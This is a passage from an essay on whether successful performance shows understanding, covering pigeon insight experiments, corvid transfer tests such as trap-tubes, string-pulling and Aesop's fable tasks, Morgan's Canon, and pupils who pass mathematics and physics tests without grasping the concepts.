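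Each experiment had a single subject, and Epstein fitted the explanation to the performance afterwards. The explanation is also flexible enough to fit many outcomes. It implied that the bird with three separate behaviours should try climbing as soon as it faced the box, because the trainers had rewarded it for climbing when it saw the box alone. The bird didn't climb then, and Epstein replied that other birds probably would. Still, even these untidy solutions joined actions that the birds had never performed in sequence.

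### The recombination argument

Recombination is the joining of separately learned responses or procedures into a sequence that nobody has trained as a whole. The pigeon experiments suggest the following argument:

1. The pigeons' performance meets the behavioural criteria for insight.
2. General learning processes produced it from parts that the birds had learned separately.
3. Those processes do not involve grasping why the box helps.
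4. Therefore, meeting the behavioural criteria does not establish understanding.

Epstein, Skinner and their colleague Robert Lanza used the same strategy to challenge the mirror test, in which an animal supposedly shows self-awareness by using its reflection to find a mark on its own body. As *Nautilus* describes, they got pigeons to use a mirror to locate a spot hidden under a bib.

Epstein thought the box-and-banana performances were insightful by the usual criteria. His letter *Pigeons, canaries and problem-solving* (1984) contrasts the pigeons with a canary that Nicholas Pastore had earlier given a similar problem. The canary needed 25 rewarded trials before it could move its box smoothly into place, whereas the three pigeons succeeded the first time they saw the problem. An observer who saw only the canary's final, practised performance might have thought it as clever as the pigeons'.

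Nathan Emery, in a passage that Shupe quotes, objects that the pigeons' behaviour came from training, earned no food and contained nothing new, since pigeons already pecked and pushed. The objection about food is weak, because the experimenters deliberately withheld food and the birds still reached an object that they had learned to seek. On novelty, Emery overlooks the sequence, which was new even though its parts were not. His point about training is harder to answer if insight by definition excludes trained behaviour. Under that definition, though, nobody can identify insight by watching the solution alone, which supports the conclusion of the recombination argument.

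The psychologist Herbert Birch gave a more demanding reading of Köhler in 1945. Shupe reports that Birch defined insight as acting in a continuous sequence until the goal is reached, while also taking into account the "meaningful functional relations" in the situation. The pigeons clearly acted in a continuous sequence, but whether they took those relations into account is disputed. On Birch's definition, then, the argument from the pigeon experiments can only be about the visible part of insight, the sequence of actions.

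### Are the learning processes enough?

The results from birds that missed part of the training show that the relevant training mattered, but not that the processes Epstein listed were enough to turn that training into a solution.

One way to find out is to build a learner that has those processes and little else. In *Reinforcement Learning and Insight in the Artificial Pigeon*, Colin and Belpaeme (2019) trained simulated pigeons on a 10-by-10 grid. A simple reinforcement-learning program controlled the birds, which could walk, peck and jump. The birds learned to push a box to a spot and, separately, to jump onto a fixed box and peck a banana.

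Few of the simulated pigeons solved the combined problem on their first try. With repeated attempts, the trained ones learned it much faster than an untrained group. Some of those with the most training were stuck for a while and then improved sharply, which resembles an impasse followed by an insight. But they needed far more trial and error than the real birds.

A simple program's failure doesn't refute Epstein, because a pigeon may generalise better or learn faster from a few attempts. But it does show that listing plausible processes isn't enough to demonstrate that they produce the behaviour. Colin and Belpaeme suggest, among other improvements, letting the program try out actions in an internal model before performing them. If real pigeons do something similar, general learning may still explain their success, but it would no longer be obvious that they succeed without grasping how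 the box helps.

### Can recombination be understanding?

The most contestable step is the claim that these processes involve no grasp of why the box helps. A defender of the ability-based account might reply that understanding a problem partly consists in combining what one knows in a suitable new way. The pigeons coped with new positions of the box and banana, corrected the box's path and stopped pushing at the right time. People also solve new problems by combining methods they have learned. They must learn to subtract before they can do long division, but that doesn't show that they fail to understand division.

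Epstein (2009), in *Why Private Events Are Associative*, suggests that thinking may be "covert autochaining", in which each private response helps to set off the next. He would not draw a sharp line between pigeons and people. If that is right, we cannot conclude that an animal lacked understanding just because its behaviour arose through chaining, unless we also conclude that people lack it.

Birch's 1945 experiment, in which chimpanzees managed to rake in food after playing with sticks, supports the same conclusion. Ebel and Call (2018), in *The interplay of prior experience and motivation*, interpret this result as a sign that the chimpanzees had learned about the functional features of stick-like objects. Marin Manrique (2013) distinguishes such general experience from the step-by-step training that Epstein's pigeons received. Play might have taught the chimpanzees particular movements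 or what a stick can do, and their need for earlier experience does not show which they learned.

But successful recombination doesn't always amount to understanding. The pigeon that climbed onto the box facing the wrong way successfully combined three learned actions, but according to Epstein's explanation, it did none of them in order to make the next one possible. A bird with means-end understanding would grasp that the box helps because it can stand on it and reach higher, so it should behave differently with a box that doesn't allow this. The reply therefore works only if the animal's combinations depend on what makes them effective, and a single success with a suitable box can't show whether they do.

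The recombination argument can hold despite this uncertainty. It requires only a credible way for an animal to produce the performance without grasping why the box helps, not proof that every successful pigeon did it that way. By Bayes' rule, the experiments make a pass weaker evidence of understanding, because they raise the probability that an animal that has learned the right steps would pass without understanding. They weaken the evidence most for animals known to have learned those steps. It is hard to say how much they weaken it for Sultan, because his early history is largely unknown.

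The performance does not show that the pigeons lacked understanding either, because a bird that understood how to use the box would also hesitate, push it under the banana and climb up. In *Is Insight Merely Response Chaining?*, Ellen and Pate (1986) challenged Epstein's account on empirical and conceptual grounds, and concluded that the disagreement reflected differences in attitude that experiments could not resolve. That may be true of the disagreement over what to call understanding, but experimenters can test whether a pigeon takes account of a box's usefulness.

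### A choice between two boxes

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, first repeated the original experiment with two birds, 1A and 2B. Bird 2B initially failed, pushing the box all over the arena for 20 minutes and often passing near the banana without climbing. In training it had received grain the moment the box touched the target, so it may have learned simply to push until food arrived. The researchers added a two-second delay before the reward and periods with no target, when pushing earned no food. After six more sessions, bird 2B solved the problem in 128 seconds. It moved the box only 27 cm, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. Bird 1A, trained in the revised way, took 166 seconds and moved the box 136 cm, with 86% of its pushes bringing it closer.

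Both birds also solved the problem with a red box, in 470 and 586 seconds. They had earned rewards only for standing on this box and had never learned to push it, but their first contact with it was a push. They might have understood how boxes could be useful, or they might have transferred the habit of pushing from the similar wooden box.

Cook and Fowler then designed a transfer test, which changes a task so that understanding and a rival explanation predict different behaviour. They offered the birds two blue boxes of the same size. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel sticking up in the middle and blunt metal points around the edge, so a bird could not comfortably stand on it. During training, the birds had earned grain for pushing either box to the target. A bird that understood how the box helped should therefore have ignored the spiked one, while a bird that was chaining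 learned responses should have pushed both.

Bird 1A took this test twice. A new bird, 3L, took it three times, with a one-box test before the third time. The table shows the percentage of movements that brought a box closer to the banana.

| Bird and test | Flat box moved | Spiked box moved | Time to reach the banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, first test | 108 cm (53%) | 138 cm (73%) | Never, in about 10 minutes |
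| 1A, second test | 335 cm (48%) | 237 cm (69%) | Never, in about 10 minutes |
| 3L, first test | 597 cm (53%) | Pushed aside early | 214 seconds |
| 3L, second test | 183 cm (75%) | 302 cm (55%) | 262 seconds |
| 3L, flat box only | 45 cm (92%) | Absent | 24 seconds |
| 3L, third test | 103 cm (55%) | 64 cm (69%) | 57 seconds |

Bird 1A had solved the one-box problem a few weeks earlier, but with two boxes it alternated between them and never reached the banana. In both tests, its pushes moved the useless box closer to the banana more consistently than the useful one. Across all five two-box tests, the birds touched the flat box first three times and the spiked box first twice, about what one would expect if they had no preference.

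Bird 3L is harder to interpret because it reached the banana every time. In its first test it briefly moved the spiked box towards the outside of the arena and then worked almost entirely with the flat one. Cook and Fowler acknowledge that this would have suggested means-end understanding by the criteria they set in advance. They discount it because the bird pushed the flat box nearly six metres along a wandering path, several times passing close to the banana without stopping. The spiked box was also out of the way by then. In the second test the bird spent most of the first two minutes on the spiked box. In the one-box test, with no second box to distract it, the bird pushed the box directly to the banana.

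### How much two birds can show

Cook and Fowler conclude that pigeons "may not possess a strong appreciation" of how such means lead to their ends. Shupe says the experiment conclusively shows that the underlying processes are purely associative. That conclusion is too strong for a study that depends on two birds. A third bird also failed to favour the flat box, but it hardly touched either box, and the researchers never found out whether it could solve the one-box problem.

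The order of the tests also complicates the comparison of times. Bird 3L had its one-box test after two tests with both boxes, so the bird may have benefited from practice. Its next two-box test took 57 seconds, less than half the time that either bird took in Cook and Fowler's first experiment, although they write that 3L's two-box solutions were consistently slower than those birds' solutions. The birds' wandering paths and attention to the spiked box are better evidence for Cook and Fowler's conclusion than the solution times.

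Cook and Fowler later rewarded bird 3L only for pushing the spiked box to the target, and by the end of one session it moved only that box. It could therefore tell the two boxes apart, so poor eyesight does not explain the result. But it may not have known how the difference affected standing, because it had learned to stand on a red box. Cook and Fowler accept that the birds might have chosen correctly if they had practised standing on the flat blue box, but they think the need for such direct experience is part of the point. Yet a bird with that practice could choose the flat box simply because standing on it had brought grain, so its success would be weaker evidence of understanding.

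An animal might also understand the difference and still push both boxes out of habit after weeks of rewards for doing so. The two-box result is therefore better evidence about what guided the pigeons' behaviour than about what they could understand. It fits Epstein's explanation well but doesn't show why the birds push towards the banana at all. Cook and Fowler still listed that question among the most compelling for future work. They also proposed putting a spiked box in the bird's path and a usable one further away, and doubted that a pigeon would walk past the spiked box to fetch the usable one.

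## Changing the task to find out what an animal has grasped

Psychologists used transfer tests long before Cook and Fowler offered pigeons a flat box and a spiked one. The best-known case is a horse.

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered sums by tapping a hoof. Hans could answer strangers even when von Osten was away, so a deliberate trick seemed unlikely. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that Hans was taking the answers from the people in front of him. As long as the questioner knew the answer, a horse could tap the right number either by adding or by reading the questioner. Pfungst therefore tested Hans when nobody in view knew the answer, for example by having two people each whisper a number to him so that neither knew the total. Hans no longer gave the right answers. Pfungst found that questioners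 unknowingly leaned forward while they waited and straightened slightly when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when they straightened.

Clever Hans was good at reading his questioners' unintentional movements, not at arithmetic, as his admirers believed. Pfungst could show this because his rival explanation predicted exactly when the horse would fail. By Bayes' rule, a good transfer test is one that an animal would probably fail without understanding and probably pass with it. Researchers have sometimes neglected the second requirement.

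### A trap that catches nothing

The trap-tube is a clear horizontal tube with food inside and a hole in the floor that leads to a trap. The animal uses a stick to push or pull the food out of one end, and loses the food if it passes over the hole. Researchers designed the task for capuchin monkeys and later gave it to apes and birds.

An animal might solve the trap-tube problem because it understands that food falls into holes, or because rewards have taught it a rule. Such a rule might be based on the distance of the trap or the food, according to Tebbich, Seed and colleagues in *Non tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem*. The rule "push the food away from the trap" would also work. To separate these explanations, researchers turned the tube over so that the trap was on top, where it could catch nothing. They reasoned that an animal that understood the trap would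 ignore it, while one following a rule would keep avoiding it. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, a 2020 review, chimpanzees tended to keep avoiding it.

Even an animal that knows the trap is harmless has no reason to stop avoiding it, because the food comes out at either end and the habit has always worked. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, point out that adult humans also avoided the harmless trap. If people who understand the tube often do this, the same behaviour in a chimpanzee is only weak evidence that it doesn't understand.

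A tube with two traps, only one of which works, avoids this fault because the animal loses its food if it chooses wrongly. In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton gave this task to eight rooks, which do not normally use tools. Seven quickly solved the first version. They could still have done so by learning a rule, so the researchers then gave them a series of new transfer tasks instead of the inverted trap, which they considered "conceptually flawed".

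*Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) describes a series of this kind with New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild. Three of six crows learned the ordinary trap-tube. They still solved it after the experimenters removed conspicuous but irrelevant features, such as a blue rim around the hole. They passed the test with the inverted tube and solved the trap-table, where they had to avoid pulling food into a hole in a flat surface. Apes often struggle to carry a solution from the tube to the table when they use tools. The crows failed, however, with a tube that had two holes, only one of which had a base and could trap the food.

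The table compares what three explanations predict.

| Task | Avoids the blue rim | Avoids any hole in the surface under the food | Understands that food falls | What the crows did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rim removed | Fail | Pass | Pass | Passed |
| Trap on top | Fail | Pass | Pass | Passed |
| Trap-table | Fail | Pass | Pass | Passed |
| Two holes, one without a base | Fail | Fail | Pass | Failed |

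The first three tasks rule out the blue rim as an explanation, but only the last one separates the other two explanations. Taylor concludes that the crows had learned about the visible features of the problem and not about gravity. But they had learned something quite abstract, since it helped them with a table that looked nothing like the tube. Anyone who thinks understanding comes in degrees, as Dellsén does, could credit them with a limited understanding of traps.

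The apparatus can also hide what an animal understands. An animal that loses its food in a trap may understand the trap but have trouble with the stick. Apes mostly failed the standard trap-tube, but Jelbert and colleagues report that they did much better when they could pull the food instead of pushing it, and that every ape passed in an experiment that required no tool. Parrots have failed most versions. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* suggests that simple habits, such as a preference for one side, may hide whatever they understand, and describes a new version in which the birds push a food container along a table with their beaks.

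### Food that the bird cannot see coming

Some crows and parrots solve the string-pulling problem within seconds of first seeing it. They may be planning, or they may be responding to immediate visual feedback. In *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling* (2010), Taylor, Medina and colleagues separated these explanations by making the food hard to see.

Four wild New Caledonian crows first had ten trials with meat on a string hanging from a perch, and three of them got the meat on the first trial. The researchers then hung the string through a 3 cm hole in a sheet of plywood, so that a crow could see the meat only from directly above. This change should hardly have affected a crow that had already imagined what pulling the string does.

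The crows did much worse. To stop the meat from dropping back, a crow must step on the string after each pull. Once they had learned this, the crows did it after 96% of their pulls on the ordinary string but only 56% with the plywood, where they also made ten times as many errors. Their attempts to pull and step went wrong 9% of the time when they looked down the hole first and 63% of the time when they didn't.

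Eight other crows had never pulled a string before they were tested with the plywood. Four of them had a mirror that gave them a side view of the meat. Two of these got the meat, and they were about as efficient as the experienced birds. Of the four without a mirror, only one got the meat, on her fifth trial and after much fumbling. Another pulled the string 188 times without ever stepping on it.

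The samples were very small. With four birds, even a change in the same direction in every bird has a one-in-sixteen probability of arising by chance, so the comparison between the ordinary string and the plywood could not have met the usual 5% standard. A need to see is also compatible with understanding, since people who understand shoelaces may still fumble with them in the dark. But these points don't easily explain why the experienced crows often pulled and stepped once, correctly, and then stopped, although they were close enough to the hole to look in. A crow that knew that pulling would bring up the meat had good reason to continue. A crow that relied on seeing the meat rise might well have given up, because the movement would have been difficult to see from straight above.

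Taylor and colleagues also offered the crows two strings, one tied to meat and one to a small rock. The crows chose the meat in 91% of trials when the strings hung straight down. When the strings crossed, so that the string above the meat led to the rock, they chose correctly in only 33% to 55% of trials, depending on the colours and patterns of the strings. They improved from 38% in the first five trials to 58% in the last five, so more experience might have taught them to follow the string.

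Other string-pullers have similar limits. In *String-pulling in the Goffin's cockatoo (Cacatua goffiniana)*, Wakonig, Auersperg and O'Hara (2021) found that seven of twelve cockatoos got the food on their first attempt at a single string. With two strings, the birds' success varied across four tests, and some developed a preference for one side. Kea, which are New Zealand parrots, also failed to show that they grasped how a string must connect to the food (*Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task*, 2021). An animal that could imagine the effect of pulling each string should choose the right one without trial and error.

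Crows may still be able to think about things out of sight. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) found that crows could solve problems in which they had to use one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the others. Taylor, who worked on both experiments, regards the later one as clear evidence of planning and suggests that tests with string, a man-made material, could have led researchers to underestimate the birds.

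### Stones in water

In Aesop's fable, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. Researchers turned this into a task in which birds use stones to raise floating food. Jelbert and colleagues first trained six wild New Caledonian crows to drop stones onto a collapsing platform, without water, and then gave them a series of choices. Each crow had 20 trials of every choice it attempted.

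| The correct choice | Crows | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| A tube of water, not one of sand | 6 | 76% |
| Objects that sink, not ones that float | 6 | 88% |
| Solid objects, not hollow ones | 5 | 89% |
| A narrow tube, not a wide one with the same water level | 5 | 39% |
| A wide tube with high water, not a narrow one with water too low to be useful | 4 | 87% |
| A tube with a hidden connection to the food, not one without | 4 | 49% |

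The 39% figure understates how well the crows did. A block raised the water by 8 mm in the narrow tube and 2 mm in the wide one, so a crow that began with the wide tube needed about seven blocks to get the meat instead of two, and often kept dropping them until it succeeded. The crows began with the narrow tube in 56% of trials, which is close to chance. They had no such trouble with solid and hollow objects, although the difference was similar, with a solid object raising the water by 7 mm and a hollow one by 2 mm.

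The U-tube, the last choice in the table, reverses the usual logic of a transfer test because failure could be a sign of understanding. The meat floated in a middle tube too narrow for stones, and one of the two wider tubes beside it was connected to it beneath the tabletop. A bird that repeated whatever brought food closer should have learned which tube to use, but a bird with a basic idea of how water behaves might have been confused by the arrangement. Eurasian jays had failed the same task, while most eight-year-old children passed it, usually by remembering which tube worked. Jelbert and colleagues therefore suggest that the crows may have failed because they had some causal understanding.

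They also give explanations that credit the birds with less understanding. The birds had to watch two places at once, the tubes stood 7 cm apart instead of the 30 cm in other tasks, and only arbitrary colours and shapes marked the correct tube. In *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (2014), Logan, Jelbert and colleagues reported the first success at the U-tube by any non-human animal. But *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm* (Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues, 2018) counts only one of five crows in that study as solving the U-tube, and none of five when the connection was visible. If the birds had failed because the connection was hidden, revealing it should have helped at least some of them. Their failure at the U-tube is therefore poor evidence that they understood displacement.

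### Learning during the test

A score averaged over 20 trials combines a bird's first choices with those it made after seeing what worked. Ghirlanda and Lind (2017), in *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, reanalysed 23,928 choices by 36 birds to separate the two. They found robust evidence of trial-and-error learning in many of the tasks and of an initial preference in only a few. They argue that the initial preferences could come from a genetic predisposition, or from the birds applying what they had learned about the training stones to new objects.

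Hennefield and colleagues went further and analysed each drop separately, because the food may move with every drop and so teach the bird something. In the choice between water and sand, the estimated odds of choosing water were

odds after n drops ≈ 0.53 × 1.04ⁿ.

The estimated chance of choosing water at the start is 35%, though this estimate was too uncertain to show a real preference for sand. On these figures, the average bird would reach even odds after about 16 drops and choose water about 85% of the time after 60 drops. This looks much more like gradual learning than like knowing from the beginning that stones raise water and not sand.

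After dropping a stone into water, the birds chose water again for their next drop at odds of 5 to 1, but after dropping one into sand, they did not reliably switch. Hennefield and colleagues infer that the birds learned from seeing the food approach and not from useless drops, which they find hard to reconcile with reasoning about mass or volume. Some of this pattern may come from birds staying at one tube out of convenience, as the crows did with the wide tube. Convenience alone doesn't explain why the birds persisted so much more at the water.

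With the solid and hollow objects, by contrast, the birds preferred solid ones from the start, at odds of 57 to 1, and did not improve. A bird that understood displacement would choose this way, but so would one that had trained with stones and liked things that resembled them. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* (2016) found that such preferences affected the choices of New Caledonian crows but not of children.

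The tasks that birds failed to learn give defenders of causal understanding a stronger argument. Jelbert and colleagues describe experiments in which jays learned some of the water tasks but did not learn to choose between a red tube and a blue one when colour alone determined the reward. The jays also did worse with an apparatus in which the food moved closer after each stone but the stones could not plausibly have caused the movement. If the birds merely connected cues with rewards, it's not obvious why causes should be easier to learn than colours. Hennefield and colleagues note that evolution prepares animals to learn some connections more readily than others. That may explain the difference, but a readiness to learn connections that make physical sense is not far from the modest kind of causal understanding that Jelbert and colleagues have in mind.

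Birds might also come to understand displacement during the test. Hennefield and colleagues accept that an animal need not succeed on the first trial to have causal understanding. They tested whether experience of one water task helped with the next, and found no statistically reliable effect. But among the tasks that birds could solve, each later position in the sequence multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 2.08. That range is consistent with anything from no transfer to a good deal of it.

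Jelbert and others have proposed hiding the food's movement from the birds, as Taylor and colleagues did in string-pulling tasks. *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks* (2017) reports that children can succeed without seeing this movement. Ghirlanda and Lind suggest painting the solid objects so that they look less like stones. Hennefield and colleagues doubt that any such change will settle whether the birds understand the task, because a critic can attribute correct choices from the start to an existing preference and improvement to feedback. They conclude that the water tasks cannot distinguish trial-and-error learning from higher-order causal reasoning until researchers specify what behavior each would produce.

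### Morgan's Canon

When two plausible explanations fit an animal's behaviour, many researchers prefer the one that appeals to "lower" psychological faculties. This principle is called Morgan's Canon, after the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, and in practice it usually favours explanations based on associative learning.

The usual reason given for preferring associative explanations is that they are simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* sets out several objections, one of which is that it is often unclear which explanation is simpler. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argued that chimpanzees' behaviour in a range of social experiments had a single explanation if the chimpanzees understood something about other minds, whereas the alternative needed a new learned rule for each result. Each rule may be simpler on its own, but more of them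 are needed. The philosopher Elliott Sober adds that simplicity makes an explanation more plausible only given background assumptions about the particular case, so it can't support a general preference for associative explanations.

Another justification is that associative learning is widespread among animals and is therefore a good first guess. Irina Mikhalevich has pointed out that this reasoning could be circular, because if researchers credit every ambiguous result to association, association will look more widespread than the evidence warrants.

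According to Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich, Morgan himself rejected simplicity as a way to choose between explanations. He thought that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and so are rarer. On this reading, Morgan's canon is a claim about how likely each explanation is before a test. That claim may be reasonable, but it can be outweighed by a result that would be unlikely if the animal had used only associative learning.

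Such results are hard to obtain because associative explanations depend on what the animal noticed, what it had learned before and which new objects it treated like old ones, and a critic can revise all of these assumptions after seeing the result. The philosopher Tobias Starzak and the psychologist Russell Gray complain that someone can construct an associative hypothesis afterwards for every possible outcome. This flexibility should count against a hypothesis. If an account fits a pass and a failure equally well, the probability of a pass under that account is only 50%. If the probability under a rival account was 90%, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 1.8. A new associative account is worth more if it yields a risky prediction of its own, as Pfungst's did.

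People who attribute understanding to animals can be just as flexible, blaming a failure on the experiment's design, and sometimes they are right. Two of Jelbert and colleagues' six crows lost motivation and dropped out before the end. The crows that ignored the width of the tube got the meat either way, so they may not have cared about using a few extra blocks. Jelbert and colleagues doubt this because other crows had preferred large stones, which save work, to small ones. In the U-tube task, the birds may have been unable to attend to the stones and the food at the same time. A failure is strong evidence against understanding only if an animal with the same eyes, beak and appetite would probably have passed had it understood the task.

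An animal could come to understand something through association, so explaining its success by association does not always rule out understanding. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers and psychologists would drop the general contrast between the two and ask instead how a particular animal does a particular thing.

### Looking at the mistakes

In 2022, Alex Taylor, Amalia Bastos and colleagues proposed that researchers pay less attention to whether animals succeed, because too many mechanisms can produce the same success. Those mechanisms may still differ in their errors, limits and biases. They call a pattern of such differences that helps identify the mechanism a "signature", and the search for it "signature testing".

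For example, after New Caledonian crows had learned to release food by pushing a platform with their beaks, experimenters moved the platform out of reach, and some crows spontaneously dropped stones on it. They might have understood that the platform needed enough force, or only that something had to touch it. Either idea would lead a crow to drop stones, but a crow that understood only the need for contact should also drop objects too light to work. In the original experiment, observers saw crows try to use a feather.

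Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, tested whether weight guided crows' choices by giving them heavy objects of one colour, which could get them food, and very light ones of another, which could not. None of the crows that solved the task preferred the heavy objects. If the researchers had recorded only whether the birds got the food, they would have missed this.

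Taylor cites a 2019 experiment in which crows of the same species judged how heavy objects were from the way the objects moved in a breeze, so the crows' mistake did not come from a general insensitivity to weight. Like the pigeon that could tell the spiked box from the flat one, crows can evidently detect a property but fail to use it when a task requires it.

Researchers have used the same method on people. The encyclopedia describes a computer model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, which assumes that they run a rough physics simulation in their heads. The model reproduces people's illusions and biases as well as their correct judgments. Reproducing both is better evidence for the model than reproducing only the correct judgments, which any accurate model of physics would do.

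We can infer a mechanism from an error only if no other mechanism would produce the same error. Chimpanzees' avoidance of the inverted trap seemed to show that they were following a rule without understanding the problem, until adult humans were found to avoid it too. One lesson is to give a test to subjects who certainly understand the problem before drawing conclusions from other subjects' failures.

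Taylor also thinks many experiments jump too far, from problems an animal can solve with visible cues to problems about invisible causes such as gravity. Taylor would prefer a series of closely similar tasks in which the animal has to infer first a hidden object, then the action of a hidden agent, and only then an unobservable cause. In 2012 crows seemed to manage the second step. They behaved as if a person they had seen enter a hide caused the movements of a stick that poked out of it, although critics have offered associative explanations for that result too. If a crow passed the first two tasks and failed only the third, a general difficulty with hidden things could not explain the failure.

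## Students who get right answers without understanding

Researchers can change the task for people, as they do for crows, and can also ask them how they reached an answer. Teachers and psychologists who have asked pupils with good marks have often found that they were applying a rule without knowing why it worked, and sometimes that the rule was false.

### Benny's rules

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old American boy whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Benny had studied mathematics through Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI) since the second grade. Pupils worked through written exercises alone and at their own pace, an aide checked their answers against a key, and anyone who scored at least 80% on a test could move on. Benny had completed more units than most of his class.

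Erlwanger talked with Benny about his work without telling him which answers were right. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put a decimal point in the result. For 2/10 he added 2 and 10 to get 12, and wrote 1.2 instead of 0.2. He got 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4 by the same rule. When Erlwanger asked him about this, Benny saw nothing wrong.

To add decimals, Benny added the digits without the decimal points, then gave the answer as many decimal places as the original numbers had in total. For .3 + .4, he added 3 and 4 to get 7, counted two decimal places and wrote .07 instead of .7. Counting places this way is correct for multiplication, so he got 8 × .4 = 3.2 and .2 × .3 × .4 = .024 right. He could therefore have scored full marks on a test of multiplying decimals even though he did not know what the places meant.

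Benny kept passing partly because, when too few of his answers matched the key, he looked for a pattern in the correct ones and changed his own to fit. The key listed only one form of each answer, so the aide would mark 2/4 wrong if the key had 1/2. Benny concluded, correctly, that an answer could be right and still not match the key. But he extended this to answers that really were different. He thought that 2 + .8 was 1.0, that 2 + 8/10 was 2 8/10, and that these were the same "no matter what the key says". So when the aide marked a real mistake wrong, he thought only that he had not found the form the aide wanted. He agreed that finding answers was like a game and called it "a wild goose chase".

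Erlwanger taught Benny twice a week for eight weeks and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny now wrote 29/10 correctly as 2.9, but he still thought that .3 + .4 was .07. He gave .7 for 3/10 + 4/10 and explained that this sum had no decimals in it. Measuring things gave him better reason to doubt his rules. He was 157.5 cm tall and his friend was 145.5 cm. He knew that their heights added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30, so he set out to find an explanation.

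Erlwanger blames the course, which rewarded correct answers no matter how pupils got them. Benny's case shows that a pupil can make excellent progress through a series of tests while misunderstanding what they cover. A single case can't show how common such pupils were, or whether Benny would have learned more in ordinary lessons, and Erlwanger recommends studying other children.

### Rules without reasons

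A pupil can also learn a correct rule without knowing why it works. The British psychologist and mathematics educator Skemp calls this instrumental understanding in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (1976). He contrasts it with relational understanding, which is knowing both what to do and why. Skemp took the two terms from a Norwegian colleague, Stieg Mellin-Olsen. He had previously not regarded instrumental understanding as understanding at all.

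In one of his examples, a student teacher asked a class for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards. The children answered 300 square centimetres. When he asked why it was not 300 square yards, they said area is always in square centimetres. Fifteen yards is 1,371.6 centimetres, so the area is 27,432 square centimetres. The children had the right formula, and would presumably have got the right answer for any rectangle whose sides were both in centimetres.

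Skemp also helped a boy who, like Benny, had learned to multiply decimals by counting decimal places, and who used the same method for division. For 4.8 ÷ 0.6, the boy divided 48 by 6 to get 8, counted two places and wrote 0.08 instead of 8. Counting places works in multiplication because tenths times tenths make hundredths. But dividing tenths by tenths cancels the tenths, and adding tenths to tenths gives tenths. A pupil who knew this could work out where the point goes in each case instead of having to memorise which problems the rule suits. Skemp did not think the boy stupid, because the boy was extending a method that had always worked.

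Skemp compares the two kinds of understanding to two ways of knowing a town. A visitor might learn a few fixed routes, such as the way from his lodgings to an office, or might build up a mental map. An onlooker who saw him walk to the office could not tell which he had done. But if he took a wrong turning, he could recover only with the map. The map would also let him find new routes between places he knew, so on both model-based and ability-based accounts, a visitor who had it would understand the town better.

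Skemp conceded that instrumental learning has advantages. Rules are often easier to learn than reasons, pupils who use them soon get a page of right answers, and even mathematicians who know the reasons often work by rule. A quick, mechanical solution therefore doesn't show that the solver lacks relational understanding. Skemp thought it very hard to infer a pupil's thinking from marks on paper. He recommended talking with the pupil, but a teacher with more than thirty pupils in a class may not have time.

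### The Force Concept Inventory

Physicists have since put some of what they learned from interviews into a written test. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced the test of the same name, which has 29 multiple-choice questions about force and motion and requires no calculation. Its wrong answers match beliefs that students commonly bring to the subject. For example, many students think that when a heavy truck hits a light car, the truck exerts the larger force. By Newton's third law the two forces are equal, and the car's motion changes more because the car is lighter. The paper lists 28 such misconceptions, with the answers that suggest each one.

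They tested more than 1,500 high-school students and 500 university students. The table shows average scores for some of the courses.

| Course | Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular high-school physics, Arizona | 612 | 27% | 48% |
| Honours high-school physics, Arizona | 118 | 33% | 56% |
| Honours high-school physics, taught by Wells | 30 | 42% | 78% |
| Regular university physics, Arizona State | 139 | 52% | 63% |
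| Regular university physics, Harvard | 186 | Not reported | 77% |

Hestenes and colleagues regard a score of 80% on the test as the threshold for thinking in Newton's terms, and even the average at Harvard was slightly below it. Wells, who helped design the test, taught through experiments and discussion instead of lectures, and he took care not to teach his classes the answers. His students' large gain suggests that the questions were not simply too hard for teenagers.

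The article warns that students with moderate scores may still do well on conventional tests. Its figures don't show this, because most groups scored lower on a companion test of problem solving than on the Inventory. Better evidence comes from Eric Mazur, who taught introductory physics at Harvard.

### Mazur's paired questions

Mazur (2007), in *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, recalls that until 1990 he was satisfied with his teaching because his students could solve problems he considered difficult. Then he read research by Hestenes and gave his class the test it described. One student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or how the student actually thought about such things.

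The results were poor enough that Mazur began to pair questions in his exams. In the spring of 1991, he put two problems about electric circuits in one exam. One was a standard problem with two batteries and three resistors, in which students had to set up and solve two equations to find a current and a voltage. The other required no calculation. Three identical bulbs, A, B and C, were connected in series to a battery, with a switch that let the current bypass bulb C when closed. Students had to decide whether closing the switch would increase, decrease or not change the brightness of the bulbs, the current from the battery, the voltages and the total power.

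Closing the switch makes bulb C go out and leaves only two bulbs in the current's path. If each bulb has resistance R and the battery supplies a voltage V, then

current before = V ÷ 3R, and current after = V ÷ 2R.

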